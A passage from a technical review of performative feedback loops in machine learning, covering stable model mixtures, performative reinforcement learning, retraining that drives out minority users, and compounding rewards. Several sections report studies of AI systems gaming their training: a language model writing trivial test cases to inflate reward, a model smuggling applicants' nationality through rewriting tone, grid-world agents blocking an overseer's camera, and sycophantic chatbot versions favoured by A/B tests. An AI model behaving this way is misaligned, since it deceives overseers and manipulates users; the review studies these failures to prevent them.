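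Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by letting the developer randomise over several models. They use no-regret algorithms, a family that includes common forms of gradient descent. Over many rounds, such an algorithm's average loss is nearly as low as that of the best single model in hindsight, whatever data arrive. The developer runs one of these algorithms, keeps every model it deployed, and then picks one of them at random for each case. They prove, without assuming anything about how the population responds, that this mixture is stable, meaning that no single alternative would do noticeably better on the data the mixture produces.

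In the example with the jump at ½, one such algorithm retrains on all past data instead of only the latest round. Starting from 0, it predicts 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖ and so on. The predictions approach ½, and the loss falls from 1 to about ¼, the lowest possible. The outcomes keep switching between 0 and 1, so a mixture can be stable without the data settling.

A stable mixture can also be worse than a stable model. In the normal example, a coin toss between θ = 0 and θ = 4 is a stable mixture. The best single prediction for the combined data, 2, does no better on those data than the coin toss. The mixture's average loss is 6, compared with 4 at the ordinary stable point and 2 at the optimum.

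A large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but be able to release a new model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) therefore presents a method that uses each deployment to narrow the search. The average gradient on the resulting data rules out part of the remaining parameter space, and once little space is left, the method calculates each deployed model's weight in the mixture. With d parameters and a tolerated gap of g, it needs roughly d·log(1/g) deployments, while the no-regret approach needs a number of deployments that grows as a power of 1/g. The paper also proves that no algorithm can do much better at high accuracy.

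For ten parameters and a gap of 0.001, the formula gives about 70 deployments, ignoring constants and further logarithmic factors. The theorem requires a convex loss, and the loss of a neural network is generally not convex. Farina and Perdomo construct a non-convex loss for which every mixture falls short of stability by at least ¼.

The mixtures this method finds satisfy a stricter condition, which excludes the coin toss between 0 and 4. When ρ is at most 1 and the other conditions of the original theorem hold, averaging the parameters of such a mixture gives a single stable model, so the developer no longer has to randomise.

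### When rewards and transitions both respond

In performative reinforcement learning, randomising over policies no longer guarantees stability. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of stability. A mixture of policies is globally stable if no alternative policy would earn more on average in the environments that the mixture brings about, and locally stable if no small adjustment would. Mandal gives an algorithm that approaches local stability in any environment, but in some environments no mixture is globally stable.

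Mandal's survival chain is such an environment. An agent passes through a series of stages and earns a reward only if it survives them all. At each stage it chooses between two actions, one safe and one risky. The environment has two versions, and the safe action in one is the risky action in the other. Deploying a policy puts the environment in the version where that policy does worse.

With ten stages and a risky action that fails 20 per cent of the time, a policy that tosses a fair coin at every stage survives with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, in either version. Suppose the agent mixes policies very close to this one, so that each version occurs half the time. Changing the action at one stage gains nothing, because each action is safe in half the cases. But choosing the same action at all ten stages would raise the average survival probability from 35 to 55 per cent, because that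 policy survives for certain in one version and with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent, in the other. The mixture is therefore locally stable but not globally stable.

The agent would not achieve this gain by switching, because Mandal's definition evaluates the alternative in the environments that the current mixture produced. If the agent deployed the policy that repeats one action, the environment would make that action the risky one and survival would drop to 11 per cent. No policy in this example can exceed 35 per cent survival, so the mixture is practically optimal even though it fails the global test. Stability neither guarantees good performance nor is necessary for it.

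Mandal proves approximate global stability when the transition probabilities always stay within a distance ε_P of a fixed reference, even if the rewards respond in any way. After enough training, the remaining gap is at most γε_P/(1 − γ)³, where γ is the discount factor. This guarantee is weak for long horizons. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, but the bound is 990,000ε_P, so it is informative only if ε_P is below about 0.0001. Mandal also proves that some gap proportional to ε_P is unavoidable when the learner can sample only a limited number of episodes, but that lower bound is much smaller.

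Chen and Huang seek a performatively optimal policy rather than a stable one, which can fall short of the optimum by a fixed amount. Their algorithm estimates the complete gradient by comparing slightly altered policies. They prove that it reaches an approximately optimal policy in polynomial time, the first such result for performative reinforcement learning.

The proof requires that the environment respond smoothly and that every policy visit each state often enough. The objective must also include a bonus for randomness in the policy, large enough to outweigh the environment's response. This last condition is a drawback because the bonus must be larger when the environment is more responsive, and the algorithm then finds the best compromise between average return and randomness, regardless of how much returns vary across episodes.

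### Prediction intervals at equilibrium

Developers can also predict a range of outcomes at the stable point instead of an average. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) study prediction sets that should contain the outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent, and so depend on quantiles rather than the mean. The standard method, conformal prediction, finds a margin wide enough to cover about 90 per cent of past cases. It assumes that new cases resemble past ones, but a feedback loop breaks this assumption.

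In the normal example, the central 90 per cent interval at θ = 0 runs from about −0.6 to 2.6. At the stable point, θ = 2, the same interval contains only 53 per cent of outcomes. Recalibrating there restores 90 per cent coverage but doubles the interval's width. Mahrous and Di Pietro found the same pattern in an experiment that combined real credit data with simulated manipulation by applicants. As manipulation increased, the coverage of intervals based on historical data fell well short of 90 per cent. Retraining towards equilibrium and recalibrating on fresh data kept coverage close to the target but made the intervals markedly wider.

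The amount of data needed for this depends on a sensitivity L, which bounds how much a change in the model can alter the probability of any event. An error in the model changes the data, which changes the next model, and in the worst case this loop magnifies the error by a factor of 1/(1 − L). The required sample size grows with the square of that factor, so it is about 4 times the usual amount at L = 0.5 and 100 times at L = 0.9.

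Once L reaches 1, no method can guarantee both 90 per cent coverage and an informative prediction set in every environment, however much data it collects. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove this with two environments that look almost identical whichever model the developer deploys. Nearly all outcomes are 1 at the first environment's stable point and 0 at the second's.

Where the guarantee holds, the intervals describe the spread of outcomes without reducing it. The 90 per cent coverage is also an average over all cases, so the outcomes for a group that makes up a tenth of the population could fall outside their intervals every time.

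## When a learner begins to exploit the loop

A recommender that only fits today's clicks isn't trained to make its users easier to predict, because its updates leave out the shift term. Developers may rely on this without realising it. In the first experiments on how this can fail, Krueger and colleagues showed that changing the training procedure can be enough to make a learner exploit the loop, even if the performance measure stays the same.

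### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it would not. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. In ordinary supervised learning, for example, a model would score better if it overfitted to the test set, so an incentive to overfit is present, but developers hide it by keeping the test set out of training.

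A learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the behaviour is too hard to learn or because another incentive outweighs it, so the absence of manipulation doesn't prove that the incentive is hidden. Krueger and colleagues therefore built environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call these environments unit tests, a programmer's term for short checks on one piece of code.

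### A wrong prediction that pays

In the supervised unit test, a system receives no input and predicts two numbers at each step. Both targets average zero. The first has variance σ² when a hidden state s is 1 and is exactly zero when s is 0. The second always has variance 1. If the system predicts more than 0.5 for the second target, s is 0 on the next step; otherwise, s is 1. The loss is squared error, so predicting zero for both targets is always best for the present step.

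If σ² = 1, for example, predicting zero for both targets gives an expected total loss of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. A system that switches to predicting just over 0.5 for the second target initially does worse, with a loss of 2.25, because an error of 0.5 adds 0.25 when squared. But from the next step on, the first target stops varying and the loss is only 1.25. The deliberate error reduces loss in the long run if σ² is greater than 0.25 and the system keeps making it. Neither target's average changes, so the gain comes entirely from eliminating the first target's variation.

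Stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters slightly after each observation, passed the test. Its gradient contains only the direct term, which pulls both predictions back towards zero.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which developers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. After every interval of T steps, it replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth, including their parameters, and then randomly alters every learner's settings. This selection forms an outer loop around the inner loop of gradient descent. The outer loop ranked learners by their loss on the last step of the interval, the same loss that gradient descent was minimising. With large populations, the combination often failed the test by learning to predict more than 0.5.

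Selection can have this effect because predictions fluctuate during training, so some learners exceed 0.5 by chance. If one stays there for two steps, its loss is about 1.25 instead of 2, and selection copies it. Gradient descent evaluates a parameter change on the present data, whereas selection compares learners on the data that each has brought about, so it responds to the direct and shift effects together. The algorithm of Hamaguchi and colleagues is designed to make the same kind of comparison. Selection works even where a derivative would not, since the variance in this test jumps at 0.5 and is constant on either side.

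Larger populations failed more often because they contain more outliers for selection to copy. Shorter intervals also raised the failure rate because selection then acts more often.

### A prisoner's dilemma against oneself

In the reinforcement learning unit test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
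|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more on the present step but lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always defects therefore earns −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. A learner with a discount factor above 0.5 does better by cooperating, but Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should defect. It fails the test if it mostly cooperates, because it is then sacrificing present reward to improve its future situation.

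An agent trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, passed the test, but with population-based training, agents in large populations often cooperated. One explanation is that selection acts over a longer period than the inner loop. To check this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a second REINFORCE learner, which maximised total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation then appeared only when T was greater than 1, consistent with this explanation.

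Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even at T = 1, when it selected after every step on that step's reward alone. Krueger and colleagues' explanation is that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its present reward tends to be higher. In their example, one of five cooperating agents starts to defect. It earns 0.5 and selection copies it, but on the next step it earns −0.5, less than the cooperators' 0. If one continues the example, selection replaces both defectors with cooperators within a few steps.

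Even without an outer loop, the same correlation can mislead Q-learning, which estimates each action's reward and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. If defecting looks better, the agent defects repeatedly, its reward falls to −0.5, and its estimate for defecting drops again. In 10 of 30 runs the agent mostly cooperated, and this behaviour persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. But these failures required a contrived start, in which the agent had an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and its previous action was set to "cooperate". Without such a start, it always learned to defect. A myopic learner can therefore fail without an outer loop, but these runs don't show that such failures are common.

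### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article a visitor will click and chooses one for the top position. The more a user likes the top article, the more often users of that type return. Seeing it also increases their interest in similar articles. Any recommender in this simulation therefore changes its users, and the experiment tests whether selection makes the changes larger.

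Each of 20 recommenders had its own user population. In the runs with selection, the most accurate recommender replaced the least accurate every ten steps. Over 20 paired trials, selection improved accuracy, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The user base typically shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps.

A more accurate recommender might cause some of this anyway, because people return when they like what they see, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Above 60 per cent accuracy, those under selection caused more change than the others, but at low accuracy they caused less. This suggests that only fairly strong learners exploit the loop. However, accuracy depends partly on how easy the mix of users is to predict, so equally accurate recommenders may not be equally good. The pattern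 also held only when the user types started out about equally common and their mix changed faster than their interests.

### Context swapping

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, in which the learners rotate through the copies of the environment after every step. An agent that cooperates still loses 0.5 in reward, but another agent now collects the later benefit of 1. Since selection ranks agents against each other, helping a rival lowers an agent's chance of being copied. Likewise, the deliberately wrong prediction now reduces the next learner's loss. If there are more learners than steps between selections, selection takes place before any learner returns to a copy it has altered.

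With context swapping, results on both unit tests were close to those obtained without an outer loop, and Q-learning passed every time. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

In the news simulation, swapping made no clear difference to how fast or how far users changed. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuited to this case because the user populations diverge, so the best recommendation for one may be wrong for the next. Swapping also removes only the incentive to change users, but every recommender in the simulation changes them just by showing them articles.

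### Myopic training of language models

More recent experiments test whether myopic training prevents language models from exploiting their influence on later rewards. In one experiment from *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first writes test cases for a programming problem and then writes the program. Another model scores the test cases for correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover, and the program's score depends on how many of these test cases it passes.

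Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the program's reward also reinforces the choice of test cases. The model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its measured reward was high while its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. Farquhar and colleagues then kept the same rewards but let each step learn only from its own reward. This lowered measured reward but improved the programs. The experiment is somewhat artificial, because the prompt told the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

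To encourage useful planning, their method can add an overseer's judgement of how much an action will help later, but this judgement must not depend on actual results. In another task, a model had to remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application and then decide on the rewritten text. When the judgement came from letting a frozen model make the decision and scoring the result, the trained model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewriting. As with population-based training, information about later outcomes had indirectly got back into a myopic learner's training.

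Farquhar and colleagues varied the planning horizon of agents in a small grid world, where an agent earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode after the first box, but an agent that blocks the camera can collect a second reward. Agents with longer horizons were more likely to block it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original data that neural-network agents did this at a rate of 91.5 per cent under ordinary reinforcement learning and zero under the myopic method.

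Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a trained one. No agent learned to block the camera, but the best agent completed the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, down from 99.9 per cent under the perfect overseer. Heath used at most about 3,000 training steps, compared with roughly a million in the original, so too little training may explain the low figure.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that their method removes an agent's incentive to control later states and rewards. The proof covers the training objective but not what developers do with the trained agents. If developers trained many agents and kept those with the highest total reward, they could bring the incentive back. Farquhar and colleagues thought the systems of early 2025 probably didn't need the method, and recommended better monitoring first.

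### Selection among deployed versions

Chatbot developers select among versions, usually with A/B tests, which assign users at random to different versions and compare the results. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Reinforcement learning optimised only the next reply in a fixed conversation, so this stage was largely myopic. Seven-day A/B tests then measured how regularly and how much people used each version. Of the eight versions deployed after launch, seven increased both regularity of use, by up to 8.8 per cent, and amount of use, by up to 19.4 per cent. A/B results also influenced the choice of training algorithm, so selection acted on how the models learned as well as on the finished models.

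The closest parallel to population-based training comes from *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026), which improved the mental-health chatbot Ash over eight cycles. In each cycle, AI agents analysed users' conversations and wrote up to three new sets of standing instructions for the chatbot. Clinicians reviewed these, and then an A/B test of about 48 hours measured how many users returned the next day. The best version replaced the current one if it did better and passed checks for safety and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree with users). Next-day return rose by an estimated 13.2 per cent in total, after correcting for the luck involved in winning noisy tests.

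Selecting for return visits rewards any change that brings people back, including greater dependence on the chatbot. Neither project shows whether this happened. The unit tests failed mainly with large populations, while Ash had at most three new candidates per cycle. But the agents designed their candidates to improve retention, so they may have needed fewer attempts than random variation would.

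Ash also had some accidental protection because Zhu and colleagues reassigned users at random between cycles, which works much like context swapping. If one version changes its users permanently, the next test spreads those users across all the versions. Selection can then favour only changes that help a version within a single test, which lasted two days for Ash and a week at Meta.

Other features of A/B tests can also hide the incentive. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that competing recommenders often train on each other's data, so one version's influence on users also affects its rival. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) adds that small tests miss effects that need wide deployment, such as content going viral, and so often favour the current version. *BAFF* (2026) discusses training each model only on its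 own data in online advertising, which leaves each with less to learn from. This would make the comparison fairer, but it would also let each version keep more of the benefit of any shift it causes, as in population-based training.

The best-known case of A/B tests favouring a harmful version is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company launched the update because test users liked it, although some expert testers felt something was slightly off. The updated model was markedly sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the update had stood out among several candidates partly because users were more likely to return daily. That fits experiments described in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are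 suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, in which people who had received sycophantic replies were more likely to say they would use the model again.

However, the sycophancy may have come from training, and selection may only have failed to remove it. OpenAI had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers without any outer loop. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), models trained to attract "Love" reactions received 9.7 or 28 per cent more of them, depending on the strength of the training, and became noticeably more positive and bubbly.

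There is therefore no evidence from deployed systems on the main question. Meta, Ash's developers and OpenAI don't report comparing the same system with and without selection, or measuring lasting changes in users. Zhu and colleagues didn't keep a group on the original instructions, because company policy forbids leaving users with a version the company believes is worse. A developer could avoid that objection with a crossover test, by giving both groups the winning version after an A/B test and continuing to measure them. Any difference that persists must then come from the earlier versions' effects on users.

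## Loops that change which users remain

Retraining can favour some users over others even without A/B tests, because users who leave stop supplying data. In the model of Hashimoto and colleagues, a system that starts out serving two groups equally well can end up serving only one of them well for this reason alone.

### Retraining on whoever stays

The model runs in rounds. Each user belongs to one of K groups, but the developer doesn't know which. Under the current system θ, members of group k suffer an average loss Rₖ. A fraction ν(Rₖ) of them stay, and bₖ newcomers join. The retention function ν falls as the loss rises. If λₖ is the expected number of users in group k, its value in the next round is

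λₖ′ = λₖ ν(Rₖ(θ)) + bₖ

The developer then retrains, choosing the θ with the lowest average loss over the current users, whose group shares are αₖ = λₖ/Σⱼλⱼ. A shrinking group has less influence on the next version, so its loss rises and more of its members leave, an effect Hashimoto and colleagues call disparity amplification. In the replicator model described earlier, a group's reward stayed the same as its share fell.

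Equal treatment can be a fixed point, meaning that the update leaves the group sizes unchanged, and still be unstable. Suppose all K groups have the same size and the same loss R. For a strongly convex loss, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that this fixed point is unstable if

ρ(G H⁻¹ Gᵀ) > K(1 − ν(R)) / (−ν′(R))

The rows of G are the gradients of the groups' losses, H is the curvature of the average loss, and ρ is the largest eigenvalue. The left side measures how strongly retraining changes the groups' losses after a small change in their shares. It is large when the groups pull the system in opposite directions. The right side is small when users are sensitive to losses or when most users stay.

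### An equal split that does not last

In the simplest example, the system predicts a single number θ. Every user in one group has the value +1, and every user in the other has −1. The loss is the squared error, and a fraction exp(−loss) of users stays each round. Suppose 100 newcomers join each group each round. The best prediction is the mean of the users present, which is 0 when the groups are equal. Everyone then has a loss of 1, so about 37 per cent of users stay, and each group holds steady at about 158 users.

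At this point the gradients are −2 and 2 and the curvature is 2, so the left side of the condition is (4 + 4)/2 = 4. The right side is 2(e − 1), or about 3.4, so the equal split is unstable. If one group has an extra user and the other has one fewer, on average 0.37 of that excess carries over to the next round. Retraining also moves the prediction towards the larger group, which improves that group's retention and adds another 0.74. The excess becomes 1.10 and keeps growing by about 10 per cent a round while it is small.

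If the developer stopped retraining and left θ at 0, the excess would shrink to 0.37 instead. The average-loss objective therefore drives this loop, even though each update only fits the present users. However, the split would be stable if users were quicker to leave. With retention of exp(−2 × loss), the excess shrinks by about a third each round, because newcomers, half of them from each group, soon outnumber the users who stayed.

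Starting from 174 and 142 users, the model gives the following path.

| Round | Larger group | Smaller group | Smaller group's share | Average loss | Loss in larger group | Loss in smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 174 | 142 | 45% | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 217 | 128 | 37% | 0.93 | 0.55 | 1.58 |
| 20 | 371 | 112 | 23% | 0.71 | 0.21 | 2.36 |
| 30 | 795 | 105 | 12% | 0.41 | 0.05 | 3.12 |
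| 50 | 2,249 | 103 | 4% | 0.17 | 0.01 | 3.66 |
| Limit | grows without bound | 102 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The average loss falls towards zero, but the losing group settles at about 102 users. Nearly all of them are newcomers, who each have a loss near 4 and almost always leave after one round. The total loss over all users rises from about 316 at the equal split to 407.

As θ moves from 0 towards 1 or −1, the average loss over current users (1 − θ²) falls from 1 towards 0, but the average loss over newcomers (1 + θ²) rises from 1 towards 2. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2020) likewise note in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* that disparity amplification can improve the overall loss.

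Other losses can make the split even less stable. With absolute error instead of squared error, the best prediction jumps all the way to the larger group as soon as that group has one more user, and no retention function can make the equal split stable. Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier for two groups that started with equal numbers and similar accuracy. Random fluctuations were enough to start the loop, and in most runs one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

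### Learning the majority first

The model assumes each retraining finds the exact optimum. In practice developers stop training earlier, which can put a small group at a further disadvantage. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) split the loss into a majority part and a much smaller minority part. They prove that, under strong imbalance, each solution for the full data lies close to a "stereotypical" solution that ignores the minority. Almost everywhere else, a step that reduces the total loss also reduces the majority's loss, so training mostly learns the majority's features first. Near the stereotypical solution the gradients are tiny, so learning the minority's features can take a long time.

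In one test with about 3 per cent minority data, the two solutions' weights differed by only 0.6 per cent in relative size, but training took 469 passes through the data to get from one to the other. Bachoc and colleagues also measured how much longer training accuracy took to reach 90 per cent for the minority than overall. They trained an 11-million-parameter network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten classes, keeping only 1 per cent of one class's images. That class took 292 per cent longer. The delay was 113 per cent when they kept 30 per cent of the class's images, and there was none at 80 per cent. On census data in which high-income women made up 3 per cent of the sample, the delay was 416 per cent.

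Larger networks generally had shorter delays on CIFAR-10, but even the largest needed 145 per cent more training at the strongest imbalance. No users leave in these experiments. If users did leave in response to errors, stopping training once overall accuracy looked good would give the minority more reason to leave than training to the exact optimum would.

### Protecting a group the developer cannot identify

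A developer who knew every user's group could monitor each group's loss, but many services don't have this information. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore propose distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst average loss over all distributions close to the observed one:

R_dro(θ) = max E_Q[loss(θ;z)], over all Q with χ²(Q‖P) ≤ r

Here P is the observed distribution, and χ²(Q‖P) = E_P[(Q/P − 1)²] measures how unevenly Q reweights it. The maximisation gives extra weight to users with high losses, up to the limit r. In practice, the developer can choose a threshold η and minimise the average squared amount by which losses exceed it. Losses below η then have no effect on training, and losses far above it count heavily.

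The method can protect unknown groups because each group is a reweighting of the population that multiplies no user's weight by more than 1/αₖ. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that if every group's share is at least α_min and r = (1/α_min − 1)², R_dro is at least as high as every group's loss. Keeping R_dro low therefore keeps every group's loss low. A smaller radius of 1/α_min − 1 is enough, because the average squared weight for a group can't exceed 1/αₖ. For an α_min of 0.1, the radius is then 9 instead of 81.

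In the two-group example, the robust method predicts 0 as long as the radius lets either group receive at least half the total weight. Both groups then have a loss of 1, and the initial excess of 32 users falls to 12 after one round. With the original formula and an assumed α_min of 0.2, this works until the smaller group's share drops to about 1.5 per cent. With the same α_min, the simulated classifier stayed about 80 per cent accurate over time, and was 75 per cent accurate even for a group with a 1 per cent share.

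Hashimoto and colleagues also give conditions under which no group's share ever falls below α_min. Each group must make up more than that share of newcomers, and the robust loss must stay below a limit that depends on the retention function. They acknowledge that developers can hardly check this in practice.

If α_min is too high, smaller groups lose the guarantee. If it is very low, the objective concentrates on a few extreme losses, which may come from mislabelled data, deliberate sabotage or the unlucky members of a group that is well served on average. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans or admissions, since the minority it protects may not be one that has suffered discrimination.

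Hashimoto and colleagues ran an experiment with people on a text-autocomplete task. They trained simple word-prediction models on 366,361 tweets, varying the share in African-American English from 10 to 90 per cent and using either average loss or the robust loss. Paid workers then retyped ten tweets each with the help of one of the models, and reported how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using it. The team used the 1,000 responses to simulate retention over many rounds.

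For tweets in African-American English, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85. Satisfaction and retention for Standard American English fell only slightly. The gain in retention compounds and would double the group's size, since a group with constant inflow b and retention rate ν settles at b/(1 − ν) users. However, the experimenters assigned the dialects to workers at random, the retention rates came from stated intentions, and the loop itself was simulated. The experiment therefore shows that people noticed the better predictions, but not that real users of a retrained system would have stayed.

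Another approach is to plan for retention directly. *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models* (2023) treats users' willingness to participate as the state of a decision process, in which the learner's reward can, for example, increase with the number of participating users. This brings the shift term into training but requires a model of how users respond.

### When users can switch to another service

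Departing users may find a service that suits them better. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) analyses several services that each retrain on their own users, while users gradually move to services with lower losses. It proves that the total loss over the whole population never rises. In the example with users at +1 and −1, two services could specialise and give everyone a loss of zero.

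A stable division of users can still be much worse than the best one. Suppose two services each predict one number, and three groups have the values 0, 1 and 6, with shares of 45, 45 and 10 per cent. The best division puts the first two groups on one service and the third on the other, for an average loss of 0.225. But if the first group is alone on one service and the other two share the second, the second service predicts about 1.9 and nobody gains by switching. The average loss is then about 2.0, and the smallest group's loss is 16.7.

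In simulations by Dean and colleagues, adding services lowered the total loss but left some groups worse off. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) finds that competing services that learn by gradient descent can become overspecialised, and proposes that they learn from one another's models.

### Arrivals that reinforce themselves

Success with one kind of user can also attract more users of the same kind. The basic mathematical model is Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one ball of each of two colours, the expected share of each colour stays at one half. But in a single run the share settles at a random level, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the spread across runs grows.

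Stronger reinforcement produces a monopoly. Gottfried and Großkinsky (2024), in *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns*, describe urns in which a colour with k balls has weight F(k). If the sum of 1/F(k) over all k is finite for at least one colour, as it is when F(k) = k^1.5, then eventually only one colour is drawn.

Shah, Blanchet and Johari (2019), in *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities*, combine such an urn with a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. Each new user sees one option and gives a reward only if they like that kind of option, which the platform can't tell beforehand. The chance that the next user likes option a is

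Nₐ^q / Σ_b N_b^q

where Nₐ is the option's initial popularity plus the rewards it has earned so far, and q is the strength of the reinforcement.

A standard algorithm called UCB chooses the option with the highest estimated reward plus a bonus for options it has tried less often. Suppose it first shows the best option to people who happen not to like it. The estimate for that option falls, while other options earn rewards and attract more users who like them. UCB tries the best option again at ever longer intervals, and each time the next user is less likely to like it. Shah and colleagues prove that the best option may never earn a reward, however long the algorithm runs.

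They measure performance by regret, the reward lost by time T compared with always showing the best option. The table shows how expected regret grows, leaving out constant factors.

| Algorithm | q = 0 | 0 < q < 1 | q = 1 | q > 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | ln T | T | T | T |
| Explore at random, then commit | ln T | at least T^(1−q) (ln T)^(q/(1−q)) | at least a power of T | T |
| Balanced exploration with elimination | ln T | T^(1−q) (ln T)^q | (ln T)² | (ln T)^q |

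Regret proportional to T means the average loss per user does not shrink to zero as T grows. Exploring at random doesn't solve this problem, because the wrong audience can take over during exploration. Balanced exploration always shows the option that has earned the fewest rewards so far. This keeps the audiences about equal until every option has earned slightly more than ln T rewards. The algorithm then commits to the option that needed the fewest tries to reach that total.

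A variant that drops clearly inferior options as it runs achieves the rates in the last row, which Shah and colleagues prove are the best possible. But it requires knowing q and the initial popularities, and in simulations its performance depended heavily on its settings. The basic version was more robust and achieves nearly the same rates.

These algorithms don't preserve a mixed audience. The benchmark shows everyone the best option until nearly all arrivals are people who like it. Balanced exploration keeps the platform from locking in a population with low rewards, but the algorithms then lock in the one with the highest rewards by design, and in both cases users who prefer something else lose out.

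A platform that can't choose for its users can still steer them by paying them to try particular options. In *Incentivized Bandit Learning with Self-Reinforcing User Preferences* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021), the platform pays until it has identified the best option and that option has produced at least half of all rewards. It then stops paying and relies on reinforcement to keep drawing users to that option. With suitably strong reinforcement, both the regret and the total payment grow only as ln T, where T is the time horizon.

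### Evidence from real platforms

Some of the most direct evidence comes from *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform. It classed users as popular-heavy or niche-heavy if at least 70 per cent of their interactions were with items of that kind, and counted anyone inactive for 30 days as having left. Close to half of the niche-heavy users left, compared with about a quarter of the popular-heavy ones.

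Disparity amplification would produce this pattern, but niche listeners might also leave for other reasons, such as a better catalogue elsewhere. Shashidhar and colleagues fitted a model to the data and predicted that the niche group would eventually disappear. The model assumes that users come more often when the recommender identifies their type correctly and less often when it doesn't, so the prediction doesn't test that assumption.

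The outcome in the model can be hard to foresee. One type drives out the other once its share of the population exceeds a threshold that depends on how difficult the types are to tell apart. In one simulation the threshold was 0.35, so one of two equally large groups disappeared. In another, both groups initially came more often, but the threshold then fell from 0.53 to 0.49, below one group's share of 0.5, and the other group began to leave.

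*Fighting discrimination with reputation* (2026) casts doubt on the assumption that worse treatment always lowers retention. It examined whether drivers leaving an online platform explained a shrinking gap between minority and non-minority drivers. When the researchers checked the drivers' profiles again in December 2018, they found no evidence that new minority drivers had left more often than other new drivers, and minority drivers overall were more likely to have stayed. However, the disadvantage these drivers faced didn't come from a retrained model.

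Researchers can also group users by the wrong characteristic. In *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of political discussion on Reddit, 70.5 per cent of users appeared in only one of the periods studied. The polarity of users' views was not significantly associated with whether they returned, after controlling for how active and well connected they were. Those who remained were an unusually active minority, so the population had changed considerably, but not because one side of the debate had been driven out.

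## Loops in which gains and losses compound

Rewards can spread apart simply because each result sets the size of the next stake, even if no user leaves and nobody's tastes change. In the betting game from the first section, a fair coin pays 50 per cent of the stake on heads and takes 40 per cent on tails. Suppose a player chooses what fraction α of current wealth to stake in each round. Staking everything (α = 1) maximises expected wealth but eventually ruins almost every player who does it.

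### Two averages of one game

If H of the first T tosses are heads, a starting wealth of W₀ becomes

W_T = W₀ (1 + 0.5α)^H (1 − 0.4α)^(T−H)

The table shows the distribution over many independent runs after 100 rounds, in multiples of the starting wealth.

| Stake α | Mean | Median | Tenth percentile | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 1.86 | 0.49 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 11.8 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 46% |
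| 1 | 131.5 | 0.005 | 0.00002 | 14% |

At α = 1, the mean has grown about 131-fold, while the median, which corresponds to 50 heads and 50 tails, has shrunk to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent of the starting amount. A player needs at least 56 heads to finish ahead. More than half of the mean comes from runs with at least 71 heads, which occur about once in 62,000 tries.

The formal definition of non-ergodic reward, which Baumann and colleagues give in their 2026 paper, compares two averages. Let rₜ(i) be the reward in round t of run i. The ensemble average fixes the round and averages over runs, and the time average fixes the run and averages over rounds:

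ensemble average = lim (1/N) Σᵢ rₜ(i), as the number of runs N grows

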